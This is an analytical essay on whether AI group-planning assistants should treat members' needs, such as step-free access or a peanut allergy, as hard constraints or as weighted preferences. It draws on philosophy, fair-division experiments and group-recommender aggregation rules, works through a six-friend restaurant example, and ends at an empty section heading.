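# Treating needs as hard constraints rather than weighted preferences in AI group assistants

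## Assistants that plan for groups, and the choice they face

A group assistant is an AI system that proposes or makes one plan for several people, each with their own needs and wishes. The plan may be a restaurant booking, a week of meals for a shared house, a rota of shifts, a meeting time or a holiday itinerary. A film service can recommend a different film to each of six people, but an assistant booking them a table must choose one restaurant, and the person it suits worst must accept it or stay at home.

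Usually, group members differ only in their tastes, and almost any sensible compromise will do. Planning is harder when one person's requirement, such as step-free access, a safe meal, a time to pray or an interpreter, conflicts with what the others would enjoy more. The assistant's developers have to decide whether to weigh such a requirement against the others' tastes or exclude every option that doesn't meet it. If they don't decide, the choice is left to the language model inside the assistant, which may handle it differently from one case to the next.

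### Products in late 2026

Instinct, a start-up about a year old, is one of the clearest examples. People reach its agent by text message, phone or email rather than through an app, and it books, buys and cancels for them. It also calls businesses on its own phone line, as Constantin reported in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (2026), so it could in principle ask a restaurant about its stairs or frying oil. Travel makes up about half the value of the transactions it handles, according to 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), an interview with the founder, Noah Shinn.

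Instinct mostly served one person at a time until September 2026, when it opened a network in which one user's agent arranges plans directly with a friend's agent. The network has produced more than 300,000 such arrangements, according to a count by Shinn that 林 and 郑 relay in *没有App、14个人、免费用*. At the end of that month Instinct added group chats, in which the agent joins a conversation among friends, including those without an Instinct account. It helps them plan a weekend trip or a dinner by researching destinations, comparing prices, organising shared rides and keeping track of the details. 商傳媒's *Instinct推AI聊天幫手 群組協作免帳號提升便利* (2026) reports the company's assurance that no agent will share its user's information without explicit permission. That promise is welcome for somebody with a medical condition, but it also means that the group's plan may not account for the condition until that person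 agrees to disclose it.

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, advertises its built-in assistant, Meta AI, for "finding a restaurant everyone in the group chat can agree on", and illustrates it with a travel club planning a trip to Europe. Friends naturally want to agree, but they can agree on a place that one of them will find difficult, particularly if that person dislikes making a fuss.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's workplace software, can join group chats in Teams, the company's messaging program. Microsoft suggests using it to plan a team offsite, with each colleague able to ask for agenda topics and logistics. According to a Microsoft help page, Copilot's answers in these chats draw on the data of whoever made the request. If one member's dietary note is in a file that only she can open, a colleague who asks Copilot to arrange lunch will presumably get a plan that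 doesn't account for her note.

Two better-known features have already been discontinued. Microsoft (2025) launched Copilot Groups for up to 32 people, with an assistant that kept everyone aligned by "proposing options, tallying votes, and splitting tasks". A month later, OpenAI added shared chats for up to 20 people to ChatGPT. Its announcement, *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), recommended them for group dinners and for "finding a restaurant that fits everyone's tastes". OpenAI kept each member's private ChatGPT memory out of the shared chat, so a person who had already told ChatGPT about an allergy had to mention it again in front of the group.

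Users have been unable to start or join ChatGPT group chats since July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. The consumer version of Copilot began to lose the feature on August 18, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*. Both companies described the change as simplifying or streamlining the product. Neither blamed low use, although Axios had noted when ChatGPT group chats launched that most users so far preferred to talk to AI alone (*ChatGPT slides into our group chats*, 2025).

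Much planning for groups will go through assistants built for one person. TechRadar reported in *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* that Muse, a newer Meta assistant, makes travel itineraries and meal plans inside Instagram's direct messages and bases them on the activity of the person who asks. Such tools can help when the traveller is also the person with the need. Smith (2026), in *The Unsung Tech That's Making the World Easier to Navigate*, counts AI trip planning among the technologies that give disabled travellers more confidence. But a parent who asks for a family's meal plan, or a friend who asks for an itinerary for five, has to relay the others' requirements and may forget one.

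Meeting schedulers have the longest research history of these tools, and one of them shows how a well-meant design can overlook a need. Papachristou, Yang and Hsu (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Collective Decision-Making*, first surveyed 45 employees of a technology company. Of these, 95% thought scheduling was an important use for such an assistant, and 27% thought the same of event planning. The administrators among them, who spend around 70% of their working week on meetings and events, reported that a quarter of plans may not work for everyone, yet attendance stays at 90%. These figures don't show whether the absent 10% chose not to come or were unable to. The usual polling tools wouldn't show this either, because they count who is free, look for a majority and largely leave out people's reasons.

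The system that Papachristou and colleagues built does collect reasons. It works in rounds:

1. A language model talks to each member privately and boils the conversation down to a short list of preferences.
2. A coordinating module proposes several options. For each one it gives reasons and lists the members for whom the option fulfils at least one preference.
3. An evaluating module scores every option for every member, and the best option becomes the starting point of the next round.

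The system aims to satisfy as many members as possible, in a balanced way, but it treats everything a member tells it as a preference. Suppose a member wants a morning meeting and cannot climb stairs. A morning meeting on the second floor of a building without a lift fulfils one of her preferences, so she belongs on the list of members the option serves. The scores in the third step may correct this, but only if the model that assigns them treats her two requests as different in the kind of consequence they carry, as well as in strength.

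### Needs, preferences and ways to encode them

A *need* is a requirement that, if unmet, harms a person or shuts them out of the activity, however much the others gain. For example, a Muslim colleague who is fasting for Ramadan cannot share a working dinner that ends before sunset. A *preference* is a wish that, if unmet, only makes the plan less enjoyable or convenient for that person. Another colleague who would rather eat at six than at eight has a preference about the same dinner. Both may ask "could we do a different time?", so the wording alone doesn't show which of them has the need. Philosophers dispute whether needs differ from strong preferences in kind or only in degree, but the distinction is clear enough for ordinary cases.

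Once an assistant knows about a need, it still has to decide how to handle it. For example, a team of eight is looking for a weekly meeting slot, and one member has to collect his daughter from nursery at five.

The scheduler could treat the nursery run as a *hard constraint*, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. It would delete every slot that ends too late for him to get there, however popular the slot is with the other seven. The slots that meet all such conditions form the *feasible set*. If there are none, the problem is *infeasible*, and the scheduler has to report that it found no acceptable slot.

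A *soft constraint* is a condition that a plan may break at a stated penalty. For example, late slots could stay on the list but lose five points each, and one could still win if the others liked it enough. This treatment suits a wish such as avoiding back-to-back meetings, which Papachristou and colleagues give as an example of a scheduling preference, but it may not suit a parent's need to collect a child from nursery.

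A *weight* is a number that sets how much one person's score, or one condition, counts in a total. The scheduler might count the father's ratings three times and everyone else's once. The five-point penalty is also a weight, but on a condition. In principle, a large enough gain to the others can outweigh any finite weight, though the rating scale or the size of the group may prevent a gain that large.

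*Lexical priority* means ranking plans first by how well they meet needs, and using preferences only to break ties. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share the first. If only two slots let the father reach the nursery, the team's preferences would decide between them. If every slot failed someone's need, a lexical ranking would still choose the slot that met needs best, whereas hard constraints would rule out every slot.

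A *right*, finally, is a claim that its holder can press or waive, and that others must answer. The father could object to a five o'clock meeting, and the organiser would then have to move it or justify keeping it. In a week when the girl's grandmother collects her, he could waive his claim. A right gives him a say in how his need is treated, which deleting a slot or multiplying a score does not do by itself.

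Several of these devices fit into a single formula. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with N users as choosing the action *a* that makes

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

as large as possible, provided that *a* belongs to a set F. Here Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves user *i*, wᵢ is that user's weight (zero or more), and F contains the actions that an explicit policy allows. Weights work inside the sum. Hard constraints work on F, before anyone adds anything up.

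Yang and colleagues used the formula to build tests for language models. In one, a chief executive and an engineer give conflicting instructions, and the higher rank wins outright, which is a lexical ordering by authority. In another, the assistant schedules a meeting in which all users carry equal weight and a valid time must fit every required attendee. Protection in these cases depends on a person's rank or on the label "required", not on harm or exclusion. Someone also has to supply the weights and the policy, so the tests measure whether a model obeys priorities it has been given. They leave the harder problem of aggregating preferences under varied weights to future work.

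### Six people choose a place for dinner

For example, six friends ask a group assistant to pick one of four restaurants. Ana uses a wheelchair, Ben has a severe peanut allergy, and the other four have only preferences. Each friend rates each restaurant from 0 to 10.

| Place | Access and food | Ana | Ben | Guest 3 | Guest 4 | Guest 5 | Guest 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loft | Stairs only | 0 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 44 |
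| Noodle bar | Peanuts in the kitchen | 8 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 41 |
| Bistro | Step-free and safe | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 38 |
| Canteen | Step-free and safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

Suppose first that the assistant adds up the ratings and books the place with the highest total. That is the Loft, with 44 points, the only one of the four places that Ana cannot enter. The arithmetic is correct, and this can happen even if nobody in the group wishes her harm. The assistant counted her 0, but the other five ratings outweighed it. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, every weight is 1 and F contains all four places.

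Suppose instead that the assistant removes unsuitable places before it adds up the ratings. It imposes two hard constraints, a step-free entrance and a kitchen that is safe for Ben. The Loft fails the first and the Noodle bar fails the second, which leaves the Bistro and the Canteen. The assistant books the Bistro, which has the higher total, 38 against 30. It needs both constraints, because with the step-free one alone it would book the Noodle bar, which Ana rates at 8 but where Ben cannot safely eat.

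The two constraints lower the group's total from 44 points to 38, an average loss of one point per person, but the loss is uneven. By going to the Bistro instead of the Loft, each of the four others loses 3 points and Ben loses 1, while Ana gains 7. Most groups of friends would think this a fair exchange for having everyone at the table, and few would want an assistant that chose differently.

The dinner is an easy case, however, because the assistant knows about the stairs and the peanuts, one good place meets both needs, and the other diners lose little by going there. A lexical ranking, a large enough weight on Ana's and Ben's ratings, or a rule that let each of them veto a place would also choose the Bistro. The encodings give different answers when no place is suitable, when nobody is sure what is in the kitchen, or when meeting one person's need lowers the others' ratings by far more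 than a point each. Should a group assistant treat a need as a hard constraint, a right, a lexically prior claim or a heavy weight?

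## Whether needs differ in kind from preferences

Hard constraints, rights and lexical priority all treat needs differently from preferences, so a developer who chooses one of them assumes that needs differ in kind. If a need is only a very strong preference, an assistant could use ratings alone, as long as the scale let people express how much was at stake. Philosophers have argued about which view is right since at least the 1960s, and economists and psychologists have asked ordinary people related questions since the late 1970s.

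### The case for a separate category

The philosopher David Wiggins, whose account is one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, distinguishes two senses of the word "need." In the instrumental sense, a person can need something for almost any purpose, as an arsonist needs a match. If Mary says that she needs a hat, a friend can sensibly ask what for, and whether anyone should help her get one depends on the answer. In the categorical sense, a person needs whatever he or she must have to avoid harm. Nobody asks what a baby needs a clean nappy for, because the word in this sense already implies the purpose.

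For Wiggins, a need matters morally when the harm would be grave, when the person's requirement is hard to change, and when hardly anything else would do instead. Ben's need for a meal without peanuts clearly meets all three conditions. Colton, in *To Have a Need*, argues that people also need whatever reduces danger. This fits Ben's case even better, because he might eat at the Noodle bar unharmed but would be taking a serious risk.

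Ana's case is less straightforward. Missing one dinner doesn't injure her, so she would have no need if only bodily harm counted. David Braybrooke takes a wider view and counts as basic whatever people require to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers, including companionship and social acceptance. David Miller also looks beyond bodily harm, and thinks people are harmed when they can't live a minimally decent life by the standards of their own society. A single evening probably doesn't push Ana below either line. But an assistant that planned this group's dinner every week by adding up the ratings would always book the Loft, and Ana would miss every dinner.

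How the assistant describes the need also matters. Many philosophers distinguish a need from its *satisfiers*, the things that would meet it. Ana needs to get in and eat with the others, and a ramp, a lift or a level side door would each meet that need. If the assistant records only "no stairs", it may reject a restaurant that has steps at the front but a level entrance at the back.

To decide whether a need has moral force, Harry Frankfurt asks whether the person could stop having the desire behind it. A stamp collector who "needs" one more stamp could give up collecting, so going without doesn't harm him in Frankfurt's sense. An addict can't stop wanting the drug, and a sick person needs medicine whether she wants it or not, so Frankfurt thinks their needs have moral force and the collector's does not.

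T. M. Scanlon's argument bears most directly on ratings because it concerns how strong a claim one person has on others. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people's gains and losses subjective if it rests solely on their own preferences, and objective otherwise. His best-known example is a man who wants to build a monument to his god so much that he would give up a decent diet to do it. Scanlon denies that strangers have as strong a reason to help him build as to help him eat, even if both kinds of help would be equally burdensome. How much someone wants something therefore doesn't determine how strong a claim they have to others' help.

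Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, quotes the example to dispute it, in an argument about whether to give people cash or goods. Scanlon himself thought that we do judge urgency by objective standards, but he found the reasons for doing so "inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning would be circular if we called food urgent because others ought to help people get it, and then said that they ought to help because food is urgent.

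### The case for treating a need as a strong preference

Brian Barry argued in 1965 that a need is always a need for some further end, such as health, and that the only interesting questions are about those ends. Similarly, utilitarians, who judge plans by the total welfare they produce, see no reason in principle to treat a need differently from an equally strong desire. An unmet need usually causes pain or frustration, so it already lowers the total.

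James Griffin supports this view with the example of a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment and an extension to their library. Exercise serves their health, which is a need, while the library serves only their wishes. Yet it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment when they are fully informed and value the library more. The example is a good reason for an assistant not to overrule people for their own good. It applies less well to the dinner, because the scholars are giving up something of their own, while the four guests who prefer the Loft would be giving up something of Ana's.

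A utilitarian can argue that the dinner ratings are bad measurements. Ana gave the Loft a 0 because the scale stops there. The Bistro would have a higher total than the Loft only if her rating of the Loft fell below −6, and a higher total than the Noodle bar only if Ben's rating of the Noodle bar fell below −3. Sitting outside while one's friends eat, or having a severe allergic reaction, could easily be that bad on a scale where a dull meal gets a 5. With accurate ratings, the Bistro would have the highest total, and the assistant could choose it without a separate category for needs.

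Suppose Guest 6 hates the music at the Bistro so much that he changes his rating from 6 to 0. In the assistant's data, his 0 looks identical to Ana's 0 for the Loft. If the assistant discards any place that somebody rates 0, it rules out the Bistro because of his taste in music, just as it rules out the Loft because Ana uses a wheelchair. It also discards the Noodle bar, which Ben rated 0, and sends all six guests to the Canteen, which nobody likes much. If the assistant lets high ratings outvote a 0, it books the Loft, and Ana can't get in. Neither policy gives the sensible answer, which is to go to the Bistro and perhaps ask the staff to turn the music down.

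A better scale would often separate the two zeros, since Guest 6 would have a poor evening and Ana would have no evening with her friends. But if Guest 6 really does mind the music as much as Ana minds being left outside, a better scale won't separate them, and the two views disagree. Anyone who relies on well-measured utility must give their objections equal weight, while Scanlon would still consider what each of them is objecting to.

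### Expensive tastes and cases on the border

A person has an *expensive taste* if it takes more to satisfy him than to satisfy others to the same degree. Imagine that Guest 5 has trained his palate until he rates anything less than a tasting menu a 2. An assistant that always tries to raise the lowest rating might well book the tasting menu, and the other five guests would bear the burden of a taste he cultivated. Most people would object to this, even if ordinary food sincerely disappointed him.

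Responsibility is a poor test of need. Luck egalitarians, who hold that nobody should be worse off than others except through choices for which they are responsible, would say that Guest 5 should bear the consequences of his taste because he cultivated it. Elizabeth Anderson objects that their view abandons people who were careless and sorts disabled people by how they became disabled. A guest who broke her leg in a reckless skiing accident can't climb the Loft's stairs any more than Ana can. Frankfurt's question is more useful to an assistant because it concerns what a person can change now, regardless of how their situation arose.

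Even so, many cases are hard to place, including chronic fatigue, because it varies. Garrett Thomson distinguishes a standing need, such as everyone's need for sleep, from one that is unmet at the moment and so gives others a reason to act. A friend with chronic fatigue always has to ration her energy, but whether she needs a restaurant near the station depends on the week she has had. An assistant that stores "short walks only" as a fixed rule will sometimes restrict the group unnecessarily, while one that stores it as a preference will sometimes plan an evening that leaves her in bed for two days.

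A strong aversion may be a preference or a need. Guest 6 may be a snob about music, or he may have a sensory condition that makes loud rooms unbearable. If he has the condition, he can't shake off the aversion and may have to leave before the food arrives. He would then have a need on both Frankfurt's and Wiggins's accounts, although his rating would be 0 in either case.

Religious practice is harder to classify. A Muslim guest can digest pork, so a purely medical idea of harm would count his diet as a preference. His diet resembles Scanlon's monument in expressing devotion to a god, but he asks only that a shared meal include something he can eat, whereas the man with the monument asks others to contribute to his own project. If the meal includes nothing he can eat, he can't take part, much as Ana can't. Miller's wider idea of harm, which takes account of what a decent life requires in a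 particular society, can include him.

People can therefore agree on the general idea of needs and still disagree about what counts as one. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, notes that relativist critics of universal needs don't usually deny that everyone has to avoid serious harm, but they object when somebody says exactly what that involves. A group assistant has to be exact, because it must classify each request as a need or a preference. The boundary also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions refrigeration and internet access as things that people once wanted and now widely regard as needs.

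Needs and preferences can differ in kind even if the boundary between them is blurred, just as day and night differ despite dusk. But a difference in kind doesn't settle how much a need should count. Some defenders of needs hold that a need's importance varies with the relationships between the people, the resources available and the burden on others. A developer can accept that Ana's request belongs in a separate category and still think that a large enough burden on the others could outweigh it.

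### The same numbers as needs, tastes or beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested whether people treat equal numbers equally when the reasons behind them differ. They asked how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who found the question at the end of their entrance examination. Each of them saw only one version:

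- **Needs.** Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrammes of "vitamin F" from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either fruit. Both men care only about the vitamin.
- **Tastes.** Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either.
- **Beliefs.** Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrammes of the vitamin and an avocado none. Smith believes that each contains 50. Nobody knows the truth.

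In all three versions, each grapefruit is worth 100 units to Jones and 50 to Smith, and each avocado is worth nothing to Jones and 50 to Smith. If Jones gets 8 grapefruit and Smith gets everything else, each has 800 units. The total is highest, at 1,800, if Jones gets all 12 grapefruit and Smith gets all the avocados, but then Jones has 1,200 and Smith has 600. The respondents chose among five divisions.

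| Jones's share (Smith gets the rest) | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit (equal units) | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit (highest total) | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Four in five respondents chose the division that gave both men the same amount of vitamin when the numbers described needs. When the numbers described tastes, answers varied more, and the most popular choice was the division with the highest total. A third of those who read about beliefs ignored the beliefs and split each fruit equally. A rule based only on the two formulas must give the same answer for needs as for tastes, and most of these respondents wouldn't have accepted that.

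Yaari and Bar-Hillel then made Smith harder to satisfy by lowering his figure from 50 to 20, so that an equal split of units left Jones with only 4 grapefruit. In the needs version, 82% again chose equal units. In the tastes version, only 6% did, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. Most respondents were willing to give Smith extra fruit because he metabolized it poorly, but few would do so because he liked it less.

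Respondents' support for Smith's needs had a limit. In a third version of the needs problem, his body absorbed only 9.1 milligrammes from each fruit. To bring the two men level, at about 200 milligrammes each, Jones would have to give up 10 of the 12 grapefruit. He would lose 1,000 milligrammes, and Smith would gain about 91. This was the most popular answer, but only 38% of the 52 respondents chose it, and most preferred a division that left Jones with more.

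Calling something a need didn't settle the division in every case, either. In another version, Jones needed vitamins from both fruits, while Smith needed only the one in avocados. Yaari and Bar-Hillel chose the figures so that the two men could reach the same combinations of benefit as in the original needs version. Only 37% made the benefits equal, while 38% gave Jones all the grapefruit and evenly split the avocados, the only fruit both men could use. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also doubt that real requests come clearly labeled. They cite the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, and ask whether he has a need, a taste or something else.

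### Guaranteeing a minimum, or helping whoever is worst off

If people want to protect the person with least, but not at any price, they may prefer to guarantee a minimum and then pursue the highest total. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report experiments in which groups could choose exactly that. They brought together five students at a time at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland, and asked each group to agree on a rule for distributing income. The students knew that a random draw would then assign them to an income class and that their real payment would depend on it. They could propose rules of their own, but began with four:

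1. Make the lowest income as high as possible, which is how Frohlich and Oppenheimer render a principle of the philosopher John Rawls, who also ranked his principles in a strict order of priority.
2. Make the average income as high as possible.
3. Make the average as high as possible, provided that nobody falls below a stated floor.
4. Make the average as high as possible, provided that the gap between richest and poorest stays within a stated limit.

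The students studied the rules, passed a test on them and, in most versions, tried them out for small sums. They then discussed the rules for about 25 minutes on average and voted in secret. Of the 81 groups that settled on a rule, 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose the highest average alone, and one chose the highest possible floor. One student wanted everybody to have "the basic things" and didn't much mind how the rest was shared.

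The winning rule and the calculation that selected the Bistro for the six friends both discard any option that falls below a minimum, then choose the one with the best total from the rest. But an income floor doesn't distinguish Ana's need from Guest 6's preference. If the friends discarded every restaurant that left somebody with a rating below 1, Guest 6's dislike of the music would rule out the Bistro. The students' choice supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone, regardless of why someone falls below it, but a developer would still have to decide what the minimum should measure.

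The groups also disagreed about how high the floor should be. Across 61 groups it ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with averages of $10,000 to $11,300 at the three North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. The students' backgrounds were weak predictors of which rule a group chose, but their attitudes to redistribution and their location together explained more than half of the variation in the floor. People who agree that a group assistant should guarantee a minimum may therefore still disagree about how high to set it.

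Neither experiment closely resembles an assistant's job, because fruit and money can be divided, unlike a restaurant booking. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, studied a choice that everyone must share. Participants recruited online played a hotel manager who saw how much each of two guests enjoyed four drinks, then chose one drink to serve them both. One drink might be worth 5 to the first guest and 8 to the second, and another 4 and 11. The second drink has the higher total, but the first is better under *least misery*, a rule that scores an option by the rating of its least satisfied person (economists call it maximin).

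Each participant made 20 such choices. Gates and colleagues then estimated how well four aims explained these choices: the highest total, least misery, the smallest gap between the guests, and the highest single rating. Least misery best described 83% of participants in the basic version, 63% when the manager was a robot, and 48% when participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. The differences between versions were not statistically significant.

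These participants protected the worse-off guest although nobody had mentioned a need, whereas only 28% of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents equalised the two men's shares when the numbers described tastes. Gates and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference, because a grapefruit given to Jones is one that Smith can't have, but two people can enjoy the same drink. Concern for whoever is worst off may therefore be a common response to any shared choice, with need as a further reason for it. The drinks task can't measure how much need adds to that concern, because it left need out and allowed no ratings of 0, so every guest got something they could enjoy at least a little, unlike Ana at the Loft.

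### From what people choose to what is right

The experimenters disagree about how much moral authority their results have. Frohlich and Oppenheimer make the boldest claim, arguing that people who don't know which position they will occupy have to reason impartially, so a rule they agree on has some claim to be fair. They found that the result held with larger stakes, losses in place of gains, and instructions that never mentioned justice. But a student who votes for a floor may only be buying insurance, as the philosopher R. M. Hare suggested when he compared this kind of choice to insuring a house against fire. In Ana's group, everyone already knows that only she uses a wheelchair, so a rule they would all have chosen as insurance without knowing this may not appeal to the others on the night.

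Yaari and Bar-Hillel treat moral judgements as evidence for testing a theory of justice. They allow that a good enough theory might eventually give us reason to reject some of those judgements, and they admit they don't know whether their respondents would divide real fruit the same way. Gates and colleagues are more cautious, and say it isn't clear that decision-makers should copy people's intuitions at all.

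This caution seems right, because a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority, and most people in these experiments had nothing at stake. If 82% of respondents had voted to let Smith go short of vitamins, few philosophers would have concluded that he had no claim to them. The results are better evidence of what an assistant's users will see as fair. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents gave different answers to identical numbers depending on what the numbers stood for, and an assistant that stores only Ana's 0 can't make that distinction.

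## How averaging rules lose a need

Group recommender systems, which predate today's AI chatbots, suggest one film, restaurant or trip to several people at once. As in the dinner example, most of them use one rating per person for each option. They combine each option's ratings into a single group score, using a rule that determines how much Ana's 0 counts.

### Five rules at the dinner table

Let rᵢ(x) be person i's rating of place x, and let n be the number of people. Masthoff, in *Group modeling*, a paper on choosing television items for several viewers, describes ten rules. Five of them are enough to show the problem:

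- The *average* is (r₁(x) + … + rₙ(x)) / n. The plain sum, which *From Group Recommendations to Group Formation* (2015) uses, puts the options in the same order.
- The *multiplicative* rule scores a place by the product r₁(x) × … × rₙ(x).
- *Least misery*, as before, takes the lowest rating, min rᵢ(x).
- *Average without misery* discards every place that somebody rates below a cut-off c, then ranks the rest by their averages.
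- *Approval* counts the people whose rating is above a threshold t.

With a cut-off of 4 and an approval threshold of 5, the four original restaurants score as follows.

| Rule | Loft | Noodle bar | Bistro | Canteen | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | Loft |
| Multiplicative | 0 | 0 | 63,504 | 15,625 | Bistro |
| Least misery | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Bistro |
| Average without misery | discarded | discarded | 6.3 | 5.0 | Bistro |
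| Approval | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | Bistro |

Only the average sends the group to the Loft, so a developer could avoid that result here by switching to another rule. The multiplicative rule, however, protects Ana only because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, and many rating scales, including Masthoff's 1-to-10 scale, have no 0. If the lowest rating Ana and Ben could give were 1, the Loft would score 52,488 and still lose to the Bistro. Adding one more guest with Guest 3's tastes would then put the Loft ahead, by 472,392 to 381,024. The Loft would also win without the extra guest if Ana liked the menu and gave the restaurant a 2.

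Under approval voting, the winner depends on the threshold. At 5, the Bistro wins because all six friends like it a little. At 6, only Ana and Ben still approve of it, and the Loft and the Noodle bar tie with five approvals each. At 8, the Loft wins. At every threshold, Ana being unable to get in counts as one missing approval, the same as if someone found the food dull.

Averaging becomes worse for Ana as the group grows. Masthoff warns that a person whose opinion is in the minority may always lose out under this rule, and that the risk is higher in larger groups. In the dinner example, each additional guest with Guest 3's tastes adds 3 points to the Loft's lead over the Bistro. The stairs are the same obstacle for Ana at any group size, but the Loft's lead grows from 6 points with six people to 24 with twelve.

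Making extreme ratings count for more doesn't help either. Masthoff found that people don't treat ratings as evenly spaced, and suggests converting them so that the steps get larger towards both ends of the scale. On the dinner's scale, the same idea would turn a 0 into −25, a 5 into 0 and a 9 into +16. Ana's objection would count for much more, but so would the ratings of the four guests who gave the Loft a 9. The Loft would still win, with a total of 48 to the Bistro's 12.

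A vote would also leave Ana out. A majority of the friends would choose the Loft over each of the other three restaurants in head-to-head votes. Some voting theorists hold that an option that wins all its head-to-head votes should always be chosen. Masthoff rejects this principle with an example much like Ana's, in which two viewers rate an item 10, the third rates it 1, and everyone rates all the other items 9.

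### A fifth restaurant

Suppose a fifth restaurant, the Grill, opens nearby, with a level entrance and a kitchen that is safe for Ben. Five of the friends rate it 8. Guest 6, who dislikes grilled food, rates it 2, for a total of 42. If an assistant first ruled out the Loft for its stairs and the Noodle bar for its peanuts, then added up the ratings, it would book the Grill.

| Rule | The Grill's score | Choice among all five |
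|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.0 | Loft |
| Multiplicative | 65,536 | Grill |
| Least misery | 2 | Bistro |
| Average without misery, cut-off 1 | 7.0 | Grill |
| Average without misery, cut-off 4 | discarded | Bistro |
| Approval, threshold 5 | 5 | Bistro |

Least misery rejects the Grill because of Guest 6's score of 2, just as it rejects the Loft because of Ana's score of 0. It treats a dislike as if it were a need. This leaves some people worse off, including Ana and Ben, who would each have enjoyed the Grill a point more than the Bistro.

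The Bistro is a defensible choice. Most people Gates and colleagues tested protected whoever was worse off, and the friends might well skip the Grill for Guest 6's sake. But friends can stop accommodating someone when they would have to give up too much. Least misery has no such limit, and would still choose the Bistro if the other five all rated the Grill 10. Masthoff lists this as the rule's main disadvantage, since one person's dislike can decide the outcome for everyone.

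Least misery can also fail the people it seems to protect. Suppose the Bistro and the Canteen have no free tables, and Guest 6 lowers his rating of the Grill to 0. The three remaining places then tie, each with a lowest rating of 0. If the assistant breaks the tie by total points, it books the Loft (44) over the Noodle bar (41) and the Grill (40), even though the Grill is the only one of the three where everybody can eat.

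Average without misery resembles the guaranteed floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students chose. It gives a different answer depending on the cut-off:

- above 0 and up to 2, it chooses the Grill;
- above 2 and up to 6, it chooses the Bistro;
- above 6, it discards all five places.

A cut-off of 1 gives the same result as checking for stairs and peanuts, but only because Guest 6 happened to give the Grill a 2. If he had given it a 0, every cut-off that removed the Loft would have removed the Grill too. The cut-off also fails if Ana is thinking about the menu and gives the Loft a 3, because the Loft then passes and wins with 47 points. The rule works only if every unmet need gets a lower rating than every dislike, and nobody has told the friends to rate restaurants that way.

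Small changes in the cut-off also matter in Masthoff's example. An item that one viewer rates 3 ranks sixth in the group's list when the cut-off is 3, but disappears from the list when the cut-off is 4.

These rules make more sense in the settings where designers first used them. PolyLens, an early film recommender, used least misery on the assumption that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. MusicFX used a version of average without misery to choose the radio station in a company gym. A low rating for a film or radio station nearly always reflects dislike, so the designers had little reason to ask what else it might mean. INTRIGUE, a system for tourist groups, accounted for children and disabled people by giving their subgroups more weight in the sum.

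### Ratings that are already averages

So far, Ana has given the 0 rating herself. An assistant that books for her may instead have to estimate her rating by comparing the restaurant's features with what it knows about her, and her need can be lost in that estimate, before the ratings are averaged.

*Finding Desirable Objects under Group Categorical Preferences* (Bikakis, Benouaret and Sacharidis, 2015) describes three friends in New York choosing a restaurant by cuisine, dress code, area, price and parking. The obvious method scores each feature for each friend, combines these into one score per friend, and then combines the friends' scores. Bikakis and colleagues object that these two rounds of aggregation "completely obscure and blur individual preferences".

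Suppose the assistant knows that Ana wants Italian food, moderate prices, a quiet room, a short journey and a step-free entrance. The Loft has everything except the step-free entrance. If the five features count equally, the assistant enters an 8 for Ana because the Loft matches four of them. The Loft's ratings are now 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9. It has the highest average, product and minimum, and it passes any cut-off up to 8. Under approval with a threshold of 5, it ties with the Bistro. Even least misery now selects a restaurant Ana can't enter, because the data no longer contain a low rating.

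The assistant might then reassure her that all is well. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) tested standard explanations of group recommendations on 271 people. The explanation for least misery tells the group that nobody "has a real problem with" the chosen restaurant. With a lowest score of 8, the Loft would get that explanation. The participants saw groups in which one member's tastes differed from everyone else's, and the explanations didn't measurably improve their understanding of how the system chose.

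Bikakis and colleagues propose comparing options feature by feature and person by person instead of combining scores. They place one option above another only if it is better for everyone. This stops the majority from outvoting Ana, but the Loft stays on the shortlist because Guests 4, 5 and 6 like nowhere else as much. To get a full ranking, they relax the requirement so that a set percentage of the group is enough. Five of the six friends rated the Loft above the Bistro in the original table, so with a threshold of 80%, the Loft would come out ahead again.

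### Leaving the rule to a language model

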